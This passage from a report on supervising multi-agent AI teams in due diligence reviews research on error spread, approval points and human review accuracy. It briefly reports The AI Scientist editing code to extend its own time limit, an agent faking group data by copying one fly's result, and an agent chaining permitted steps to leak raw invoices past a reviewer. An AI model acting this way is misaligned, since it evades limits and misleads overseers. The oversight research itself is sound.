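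*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the arrangement of a team changes how far errors spread. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. In an independent team, agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centrally coordinated team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks what comes back. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centrally coordinated teams by a factor of 4.4.

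The amplification figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the traces, so a figure of seventeen does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers. The average failure rates were much closer together: 53% for a single agent, 54% for a centrally coordinated team and 63% for an independent one. The worst arrangement therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. The amplification figure did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other features of a team.

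The paper's figures for errors like the missing footnote, where a team leaves out a fact it had already established, matter more for due diligence. Independent teams made this kind of error in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centrally coordinated teams.

### One agent or several

Teams helped most in finance. In Kim and colleagues' tests of a junior financial analyst's work, a single agent succeeded 35% of the time and a centrally coordinated team 63%. One agent on the team could study regulation while others read company filings and examined operations. On planning tasks in a simulated game, where every move depended on the previous one, all four kinds of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

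Adding agents also tended to worsen results on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones exceed that rate on many more tasks, so the case for teams may have weakened. In *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026), the plans GPT-6.1 Sol chose as a team cost the same as those it chose as a single agent for five of eight electricity systems, and slightly more for the other three.

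Teams' advantage in tests comes partly from using more computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave a single agent and a team the same total number of tokens for thinking. The single agent matched or beat the team, except when its ability to use its context (the text it holds at one time) had degraded too far.

That exception matters for a data room with 45 million tokens. Kim and colleagues' runs averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning, so their tests say little about work on this scale. Anchan and Sen's model compares the two costs directly: a single agent makes more errors as its context fills up, while a team loses information at each handoff. They use the example of an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. A chain of fresh agents, each handling one transaction, does better once the number of transactions L is large enough:

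L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

Here h is the chance that a handoff fails, s is the length of the summary passed on, and k is the number of tokens that each transaction adds. λ is roughly the increase in a step's chance of failure for each extra token in the context. If handoffs fail about 2% of the time, summaries are 300 tokens long, each transaction adds 400 tokens and λ is five in a million, the threshold is 21.5. A single agent is therefore less likely to fail on a ledger of up to 21 transactions. On longer ledgers the chain is less likely to fail, and its risk falls further if each agent takes four or five transactions, because there are fewer handoffs.

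Those values are illustrative. When Anchan and Sen measured the costs for one model on a real test, they predicted that the chain would start to do better at ten transactions. It did do better at 20, 50 and 100, but they did not test fewer than 20, so they did not observe the switch.

In this model, an agent that clears its context and continues from its own summary has the same disadvantage as two agents passing work between them, so the important choice is where to divide the work. The firm can split the contracts into batches, because one lease rarely changes the meaning of another. It should keep the revenue calculation with one agent from the ledgers to the total, because each step depends on the last.

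### An orchestrator or peers

The firm also has to choose whether the agents report to an orchestrator or discuss their findings as equals. On the finance tasks, the choice hardly affected the success rate, which was 63% with an orchestrator and 61% among peers. Across all tasks, peers left out established facts in 11.2% of cases, somewhat more often than agents reporting to an orchestrator.

When agents discuss an acquisition as peers, the important finding may belong to the one agent that read the relevant contract, and groups tend to overrule such agents. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, the group suppressed a correct minority in 13.5% of cases, and a correct minority won the others over in 5.8%. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case where peer criticism eliminated a minority view. Removing the discussion is not enough,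 because the paper also describes agents working in sequence that gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

An orchestrator gives the supervisor one place to look, but it can mislead the whole team at once. In ten of Wang and colleagues' runs, the fault began when a manager agent gave its group a garbled or substituted version of the task, and the agents answered the wrong question. An orchestrator can also pick the wrong specialist. Ma and colleagues simulated a contract review in which only one reviewer had access to the necessary policy. In 149 of 240 runs, the work went to another reviewer, and confidence could influence the choice more than relevant ability.

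In Kim and colleagues' study, teams that combined both arrangements used the most tokens, about six times as many as a single agent. Coordination failures made up 12.4% of their errors, compared with 1.8% for teams with only an orchestrator.

For due diligence, an orchestrator seems the better choice, but it should pass on the partner's request word for word alongside its own instructions, and it should not be able to close an objection by itself. The contracts agent's $20 million would then stay on a list of open differences, visible to the partner, until someone explained it with a document.

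### Acceptance conditions fixed at the start

An acceptance condition states what a piece of work must satisfy before another agent may use it. The partner might require that revenue come from the audited accounts and that the customer totals add up to within 1% of it. Either condition would have stopped the $24 million. Writing the conditions before the run matters because an agent that has already produced a figure can easily find a standard the figure meets.

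Wang and colleagues estimated from reading the traces that written conditions of this kind would have covered the error in 67% of their failed runs. They did not rerun the agents with the conditions in place.

Elina tested the idea with Maat, a tool from Elina's own company. At each handoff, software with no language model compares the result with a written contract. If the contract allows a 10% discount and an agent applies 40%, the software stops the work, even if the arithmetic is correct. The tests covered 522 trials of six simulated workflows, including insurance claims and invoicing, with planted errors.

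The first version of the paper reported improvements in all six workflows. Elina then found that some of the scoring had counted any early stop as a success. A manual review showed that 35 of the 94 stops (37%) were false alarms. Among the runs that finished or stopped for a genuine error, scores rose by 8% to 29% in five workflows and barely changed in the sixth. When false alarms were counted as failed work, the checked team did worse than the unchecked one in four of the six workflows.

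Faults in the checks themselves caused the false alarms, so a firm has to test its conditions on old deals before relying on them. It also has to let agents report that they could not complete a check, because an agent that can only enter "agrees" or "disagrees" has to invent an answer when a scan is unreadable. Even then, the conditions catch only the errors that somebody thought to write a condition for, so a false statement about why a customer is unhappy could pass all of them.

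### A source attached to every fact

In Wang and colleagues' study, requiring a source for every stored fact was the most direct remedy in 20 of the 95 runs, more than any other control. Most of these runs involved invented information, which has no source to attach. Under this rule, the accounts agent could not have recorded agreement with the audited accounts without citing a page in them.

The format of a model's report affects whether anyone can check its references. Ma and colleagues had the same model report problems in 100 traces, both in a fixed format and in response to a simple request for free text. In the fixed format, 80 of its 81 findings had references that led to an actual step in the trace, compared with 42 of 87 in free text.

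But a reference would not have exposed the revenue error. The $24 million does appear in the seller's presentation, and an agent could cite the page accurately while leaving out the footnote. The record therefore needs to show what kind of figure it is:

| Entry | Revenue figure |
|---|---|
| Value | $24 million |
| Basis | Latest month multiplied by twelve |
| Status | Seller's estimate, not audited; includes unsigned contracts |
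| Source | Seller's presentation, page 7, with the footnote quoted |
| Used in | Largest customer's share; proposed price |
| Replaced by | $20 million, audited accounts, page 12 |

Separate entries for basis and status make it harder to drop a qualification without anyone noticing. They also let the orchestrator see when two agents that agree have both relied on the same page. But they add text to write and read, so it makes sense to keep full records for facts that affect the price or a serious risk and a plain page reference for the rest.

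Such records may not fully solve the problem. After Ma and colleagues changed the discount workflow to preserve the decision's status, the targeted error still occurred in 3 of 20 runs. In the other four simulations, each run 20 times, their repairs eliminated the targeted error.

### Keeping old versions

The last two entries in the table, "used in" and "replaced by", make a correction possible. When the audited figure arrives, the orchestrator can find the customer's share and the proposed price and have both recalculated. Without a list of where each figure is used, the team may correct a figure in one file and leave it in another, as happened with the payment in *DeliverBench*. If agents overwrite the old figure, the partner can't tell which conclusions predate the correction.

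Restoring an agent to an earlier state often isn't enough to fix an error. Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring the state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated it. For example, if the orchestrator's instructions still contain the $24 million figure, restarting the accounts agent won't correct the error.

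Old versions also carry a risk, because an agent searching the files may find the superseded spreadsheet before the current one. The firm should move old versions out of the agents' working folders while keeping them available to people. Storage costs little, but someone has to maintain the list of what depends on what, and a missing entry would be hard to notice.

### Returning to the original documents

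None of these records helps if every agent relies on the document reader's index. An agent should reopen the original document to check each important figure before anyone uses it in a calculation. Wang and colleagues judged that checking beliefs against the outside world in this way would have caught the error in 43% of their runs.

Experiments also suggest that access to evidence matters more than the size of the team. When Pitre and colleagues let debating agents retrieve documents, the failure rate on two sets of questions fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. The drop in failures probably overstates the value of checking evidence a second time, because the agents without retrieval had no documents.

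Checking the evidence again can also keep a team from deferring to authority. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, a vice-president with power over the reviewing agent wrongly blamed a supplier for an incident. The agents endorsed the accusation in 20% of runs, compared with 1.7% when an intern made it. After a redesign required an independent comparison with the evidence before the official record was written, none of 20 runs repeated the accusation. Agents may similarly defer to a figure supplied by the seller's finance director.

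Rechecking takes a modest amount of reading if the team rechecks only the facts it uses. Documents in the imitation deal described earlier average about 13,000 tokens. If the memorandum relies on 200 facts and an agent opens one document for each, it reads about 2.6 million tokens, less than 6% of the data room. Rechecking at the end would take the same amount of reading but help less, because other agents would already have built on the errors.

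A second reading can't correct errors in the source document. It also won't catch a contract that no agent listed, since no one has an entry to check against the document.

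## Setting approval points and supervising the work in progress

Good records let a partner see an error, but someone still has to decide when to check the work and when the agents must wait for approval. Many of these decisions take the least effort before the run, when no agent has yet built on a wrong assumption.

### What to settle before the run

The partner should first write down the method. For the acquisition, that might mean taking revenue from the audited accounts, calculating customer shares from invoices, and reading every contract in full instead of searching for keywords. The biologists Passi and Singh observed argued about how much method to put in an agent's instructions. One worried that too much would "smuggle a solution" into what was supposed to be a test. A firm isn't testing its agents on a live deal, so it has less reason to leave out detail. In a small experiment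 at the laboratory, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, although the detailed ones used more tokens.

The partner then chooses which folders the agents may open and which tools they get. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends favouring drafts, trial runs and other reversible steps. In the acquisition, the agents could draft and save a message to the seller but would have no tool for sending it.

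The budget limits time, tokens or tool calls, and software that the agents can't change should enforce it. Passi and Singh describe Sakana AI's test of The AI Scientist, a system that runs its own experiments. When experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The partner also has to decide what happens when the budget runs out. The agents should stop and list what they haven't read, because otherwise they may write a report that looks complete but covers only two-thirds of the contracts.

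Finally, the partner sets the conditions for stopping, such as an unreadable set of accounts or two revenue figures that differ by more than 1%. The firm should name who may halt the run, withdraw the agents' access or order a rerun. The law sometimes requires that someone have this power.

People find it hard to write such rules in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules written beforehand blocked fewer unauthorised actions than case-by-case approval or an automatic check. People had set most of their rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision.

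### Approving the plan or every action

Approving a plan takes one decision, and people seem to consider it carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds. Reviewers also can't tell from a plan whether the agents will follow it, or what they will do if a scan is unreadable.

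Approving every action gives the person many more chances to stop a mistake, but each review takes attention. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

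Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. The people who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Even so, 17% is a poor catch rate for people who had barely started.

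A careful reviewer can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the auditor that file. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so the reviewer has to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

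Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each person judged six harmful requests and six harmless ones.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
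| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The advantage of the combined statement over the log could be due to chance. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved the same number of harmful requests with either screen, 7 of 30.

Even the plainest screen had a much higher catch rate (45%) than Anthropic's test. One likely reason is that half of the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, so they kept finding something to refuse. A partner who sees one bad request in several hundred will probably do worse than the rates in the table.

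### Approving results along the way

A person can also approve intermediate results, such as a finished list of contracts or a revenue figure, before other agents use them. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. Of these, 81% preferred checks during the task to a single check at the end, and checking during the task cut the time to finish by 13.54%. The eight participants in an earlier study typically looked for an error by reading the history from the beginning, so a late check left them more to read and redo.

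A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how often to check. If each check takes c minutes and comes after every k steps, checking costs c/k minutes per step. An error wastes about half the steps since the last check. If each step has a chance p of going wrong and takes t minutes to redo, errors cost about p × t × k/2 minutes per step. The total is lowest when:

k = √(2c / (p × t))

If a check takes 15 minutes, each step has a 3% chance of error and redoing a step takes 20 minutes, the best interval between checks is about seven steps. But this assumes that the check catches every error and that all steps matter equally. Revenue affects the customer shares, the price and several findings, so it is worth checking as soon as the accounts agent has calculated it.

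### The fly's legs and the shifted frame

The reviewer also needs a quick way to tell whether a result still follows the method. Passi and Singh describe a task in which an agent had to label a fruit fly's leg movements as "stance", when the leg was on the ground, or "swing", when it was in the air. Software had already recorded the position of each leg tip in every video frame. The agent had to convert these positions into speeds, smooth them, and label speeds below 20 millimetres per second as stance. The labels made sense only while the fly was walking, so the agent also needed a second file that marked the walking periods.

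The lead researcher's first check was the plot described earlier, in which the lines for the fly's left and right front legs should rise and fall in turn. But the plot can look right even when every label is wrong. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, each label shifts by one frame, but the code still runs and the plot still shows the legs alternating.

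A supervisor who monitors a few signals that the method depends on should know which errors each one would miss. For example, if the customer names slip down one row in the accounts agent's spreadsheet, revenue by customer still adds up to the audited $20 million, but the largest share, 30%, is listed under the wrong customer. Comparing that customer's figure with its invoices would expose the mistake.

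The laboratory's team examined its runs after they had finished, so the case is useful for choosing signals but doesn't show how often a person watching a live run would catch an error in time.

### What developers do while agents work

Software developers have more experience supervising agents than most professionals. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All but one used agents several times a week, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

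The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, sometimes watched it work, and reviewed the result. They put much more effort into planning and reviewing than into watching. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and they noticed trouble through indirect signs such as an unusually long run. When they caught a mistake in progress, their corrections didn't reliably work. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. Several treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, although agents can depart from their plans.

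Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers needed to watch the agents so little because they delegated small tasks that finished quickly. A due-diligence run is much longer. Developers can also test whether their code works and usually restore an earlier version, but no test will show whether a customer is about to leave. The participants were heavy users at well-funded companies, mostly with years of programming experience, so a partner may understand the agents less well. Busy partners will probably still watch as little as the developers did, although these differences make that harder to justify.

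Usage records show a similar move away from approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be replacing routine approval with occasional intervention, though the figures don't show whether they intervene at the right moments.

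In a 2026 survey by Salerno and colleagues, software practitioners reported being more careful. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default, though respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, and 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. Given how few testers refused the dangerous command, the share who read requests carefully may be much smaller than the survey suggests.

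### When the agents should ask

Escalation requires the least human attention of these arrangements, but it misses any problem that nobody has set a condition for. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists sensitive data, irreversible actions and low confidence as common triggers.

Agents already ask for help fairly often. On the most complex goals in Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask a question in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. But an agent asks only when it recognises that it is unsure. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that an agent was wrong about its reasons 10% of the time but still sounded very confident. In *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send*, Farrell (2026) describes the same problem in accounting, saying that polished work no longer helps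 a reviewer find the weak parts.

A firm can test whether its agents' confidence is useful by running them on a closed deal. Suppose the agents record 200 facts, of which 10 are wrong, and flag 20 as doubtful. If the flagged facts include only two of the errors, escalating them catches 20% of the errors. Picking 20 facts at random would catch 10% on average, so the flags are only slightly better than chance. If the flagged facts include eight of the errors, the firm has a good trigger for escalation.

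Until the firm has run such a test, it is safer to rely on conditions that software can detect without the agent's judgment, such as conflicting figures, a fact with no source, or an agent that keeps repeating itself. *LEASH* (2026) uses signs that a run has stalled, such as an agent repeatedly opening, inspecting and closing the same kind of file. It then hands the work to a stronger agent, but a firm could send it to a person instead. An incomplete check should also trigger escalation. The monitoring software that Hossain and colleagues built gives a separate verdict of "unknown" when evidence is missing, and in their tests it blocked actions with that verdict as well as forbidden ones.

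Escalating every action to a human reviewer can be less safe than escalating only the riskiest ones. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one. When all 125 actions went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When only the riskiest 64% of actions were sent, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan assumed the fatigue and tested no people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the result shows why a firm should count its escalations and remove triggers that rarely lead reviewers to a problem.

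Turan also had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one only 45. An instruction to "escalate anything risky" is therefore too vague. "Escalate any contract worth more than $500,000 that the buyer's competitors could cancel" would be easier to follow, although it would still require a list of competitors.

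### How many agents one person can supervise

Nobody seems to have measured this directly for professional analysis. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer, Kai, describes running three or four sessions at once and checking in when needed, but going back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams. This is one customer's account on the seller's website, with no count of missed errors, so it is weak evidence, though stronger than the forecast of 40 agents per accountant.

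The number of agents may be the wrong thing to count, because a team with a single orchestrator can look like one agent while doing the work of five. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed couldn't tell what an agent's sub-agents were doing or what instructions they had.

Counting the decisions that reach the supervisor is more useful than counting agents. The median time for Hossain and colleagues' combined statement was 33 seconds, and at that pace 60 requests an hour would take 33 minutes. The supervisor would also pass 50 requests within the first hour, and in Anthropic's test refusals had fallen to about 5% by the 50th request. Professional decisions usually take longer than 33 seconds, so the real limit is probably below 60 requests an hour. A partner may find it easier to supervise five agents that produce three well-prepared decisions a day than one agent that asks for permission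 every minute.

### Three approval points in the acquisition

The due-diligence team could stop for approval of the plan, the revenue figure and the questions to the seller. It would also have to wait for the partner to judge whether the main customer will leave, since the firm never delegated that decision.

| The agents wait before | The partner must see | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the analysis, once the index is ready | The written method; the number of files received and indexed; unreadable or missing files; which agent reads what; the budget | The audited accounts are unreadable, or no agent has the leases |
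| Using the revenue figure anywhere else | The page from the audited accounts beside the seller's figure; how each was calculated; the total by customer; invoices for the largest customer; unexplained differences | The figures disagree and no document explains why |
| Sending questions to the seller | The exact text, recipient and attachments; the files behind each attachment; the client's restrictions, word for word; what the seller would learn | The message reveals something the client wants to keep private |

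When reviewing the plan, the partner should compare the number of files in the index with the seller's list, because any files the document reader left out will be missing from the index. The method is also easiest to change at this stage.

At the second approval point, the partner would see the revenue figures of $24 million and $20 million side by side, with the footnote about unsigned contracts. If asked only to "approve revenue of $24 million", the partner would have no reason to hesitate. The contracts agent can keep reading while the partner decides, since most clauses don't depend on revenue.

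The questions to the seller need the most care because nobody can unsend them. Suppose the agents attach a customer list to a harmless question about renewals. They made the list by copying the accounts agent's spreadsheet, which still includes a sheet with the client's proposed price. Checking only the recipient and the question would not reveal this, so the partner has to see where the attachment came from and open it before approving the message.

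If the partner is busy, the agents should keep waiting, even if that delays the report. A rule that treats silence as approval after an hour would let the message go out without anyone having read it.

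## Reviewing the finished analysis

At the end of the run, the partner has a memorandum, perhaps forty pages long, with a severity rating and a page reference for every risk. The approval points should have removed some errors, but the partner still has to decide whether to adopt the document, and its appearance is little help in deciding.

### Why a wrong report can look right

A junior who isn't sure about a lease usually hedges, leaves a question in the margin or comes to ask, and reviewers learn to look hardest in those places. Accounting Today's *The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk* points out that generative AI gives no such warning, because its text reads as equally confident and well structured whether or not the data behind it are accurate.

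A numerical check doesn't always help either. In the fruit-fly case from Passi and Singh, the agent's figures fell within tolerance even though the agent had in effect copied one fly's data to stand for the whole group.

Suppose five flies speed up by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 millimetres per second when the light comes on, an average of 3. An agent that takes the shortcut of copying one fly's result five times would get 3 from the middle fly but 1 from the first. Even when the average is right, the effect would look identical in every fly, so a scientist would trust it far more than the data justify.

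A partner reviewing a memorandum therefore has to examine how the agents reached their conclusions.

### Three studies of people checking an agent

Better software can make that examination faster, but it may not make people better at finding errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, who checked the work of an agent that browses the web.

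In the first study, people ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six people noticed, but none of the three got the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked each claim to a screenshot, and a specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each format was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that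 the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart mostly showed the agent's plan, which could be sensible even when the agent had misread a page.

For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full trace and linked each item to the evidence. They compared this with the ordinary display:

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
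| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The accuracy gain is even less impressive than it looks. The published averages imply that people found 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole improvement came from correct answers, of which people rejected two with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

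Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements raised participants' confidence. The display also showed a check mark when the agent's trace wrongly recorded a requirement as complete. The study had 12 participants, too few to rule out a modest benefit. Participants could also use the web to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. A firm that buys a review tool should still test whether its staff find more errors with it, because they will probably feel more confident even if they don't.

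### Doctors and faulty drafts

Professionals also miss many errors in short texts within their own field. In one simulation, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 draft replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal properly with the errors, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error.

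A wrong suggestion can also change an expert's reading of the evidence. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly, compared with 79.7% when it was correct. For the most experienced group, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

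People and models can make the same mistake without automation bias, because they find some of the same cases hard. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 simulated consultations. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors made the same mistake 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% if they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall, the assistant helped the doctors, who had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases with it and 62.3% without it.

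The 38.8% matters for choosing a reviewer. If the partner would misread an unusual clause in the same way as the contracts agent, the partner won't catch the error even by reading carefully, but a colleague from a different specialty might.

Telling people to be sceptical is unlikely to be enough. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted the AI's wrong recommendations less but still accepted half of them. The study contrasts this with earlier work on 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI when judging images in their own specialty.

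Explanations only sometimes help reviewers catch a model's errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased answers from a language model often left doctors' diagnoses unchanged or made them worse, and showing the doctors the model's reasoning didn't undo the effect.

Specific warnings seem to work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Doctors who saw the model's general accuracy, plus a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice, though the true effect could be from about 1 to 14 points. Three other language models produced the ratings, so the reliability of such warnings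 depends on the models that rate the advice.

### When review makes the result worse

Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time, and its reviewer corrects 50% of the agent's errors but also changes 6% of its correct results to wrong ones. Of 1,000 results, 900 are right before the review. The reviewer corrects 50 of the 100 errors and makes 54 of the correct results wrong. That leaves 896 right, or 89.6%, so the firm has paid for a review that slightly reduced accuracy.

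The general formula is:

final accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

Here a is the agent's accuracy, w is the wrong-override rate and c is the catch rate. Review improves accuracy only if w is below c(1 − a)/a. With a catch rate of 50%, that limit falls quickly as agents improve:

| Agent's accuracy | Wrong-override rate above which review does harm |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 2.6% |
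| 99% | 0.5% |

The rates in the example are realistic. With the ordinary display in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, people caught 13 of 24 errors (54%) and rejected 2 of 24 correct answers (8%). At those rates, reviewers would reduce an agent's accuracy from 90% to about 88%, though the 8% figure is based on only two rejections.

Larger collections of experiments show the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone. The average gap was 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect.

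That average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. One set of experiments found both results using the same design for different tasks. The AI scored 73% at spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the two together scored 69%. The AI also scored 73% at identifying birds, but people scored 81% and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

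These experiments mostly predate modern chatbots, but the pattern has lasted. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI and found that people working with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. This figure comes from only 171 comparisons because most studies didn't test the AI alone. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

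In a medical trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 50 physicians access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

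### What changes the sum

Reducing wrong overrides can improve accuracy more than raising the catch rate. In the example, cutting the wrong-override rate from 6% to 2% brings final accuracy to 93.2%, compared with 91.6% from raising the catch rate from 50% to 70%. Reducing wrong overrides may also be easier. The firm can require anyone who changes a finding to cite a document that supports the change, and anyone with an unsupported doubt to record it as a question.

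Doctors' overrides of AI diagnoses show why such a rule is worth having. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. They rejected an AI diagnosis that differed from their own 104 times and were right in 33 of those cases. The AI may also have been wrong in some of the other 71, so they can't all be counted as rejections of a correct diagnosis. Results varied widely with seniority. Professors were right in 11 of 26 rejections, senior residents in 14 of 30 and junior residents in 8 of 48.

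It also helps to have people review only the results where they are likely to do better than the agent. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI that judged whether statements were factual was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people. On the statements where the AI had low confidence, however, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Having people judge only those statements raised the combined accuracy to 89.3%. By these figures, people judged only about 15% of the statements. A due-diligence team could divide its review the same way if its agents' low confidence proves to be a good predictor of errors.

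Better agents make the reviewer's job harder because they lower the acceptable rate of wrong overrides, as the table shows, and make errors rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve.

However, the formula counts every error as equally serious. The mistaken revenue figure would have cost the client $16 million, so preventing it would be worth making many minor severity ratings wrong. Reviewers also seem to notice large errors more easily. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some that researchers had deliberately made wrong. They detected 29% of errors that were two points off, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Review can therefore reduce the total damage even when it slightly lowers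 the share of correct results, although the experts still missed nearly half of the largest errors.

The formula overstates how effective reviewers are, because it assumes that they correct every error they catch. None of the people who noticed the estimated aquarium price managed to correct it. In due diligence, a warning about a problem that nobody can resolve is still useful to the client, so the memorandum should report the problem as unresolved.

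Few partners know their catch rate or wrong-override rate. A firm can measure both by having its reviewers check an agent's report on a closed deal.

### Before opening the memorandum

The procedure below has six steps, and the evidence for some is much better than for others. Nobody seems to have tested them together.

The partner should form a view before reading the agents' conclusion. The partner can't read the whole data room, but might get through the audited accounts and the three or four largest contracts in an hour or two. The partner then writes down the revenue, the most likely threats to the deal and a rough price. The review can start with any points where the memorandum differs from these notes.

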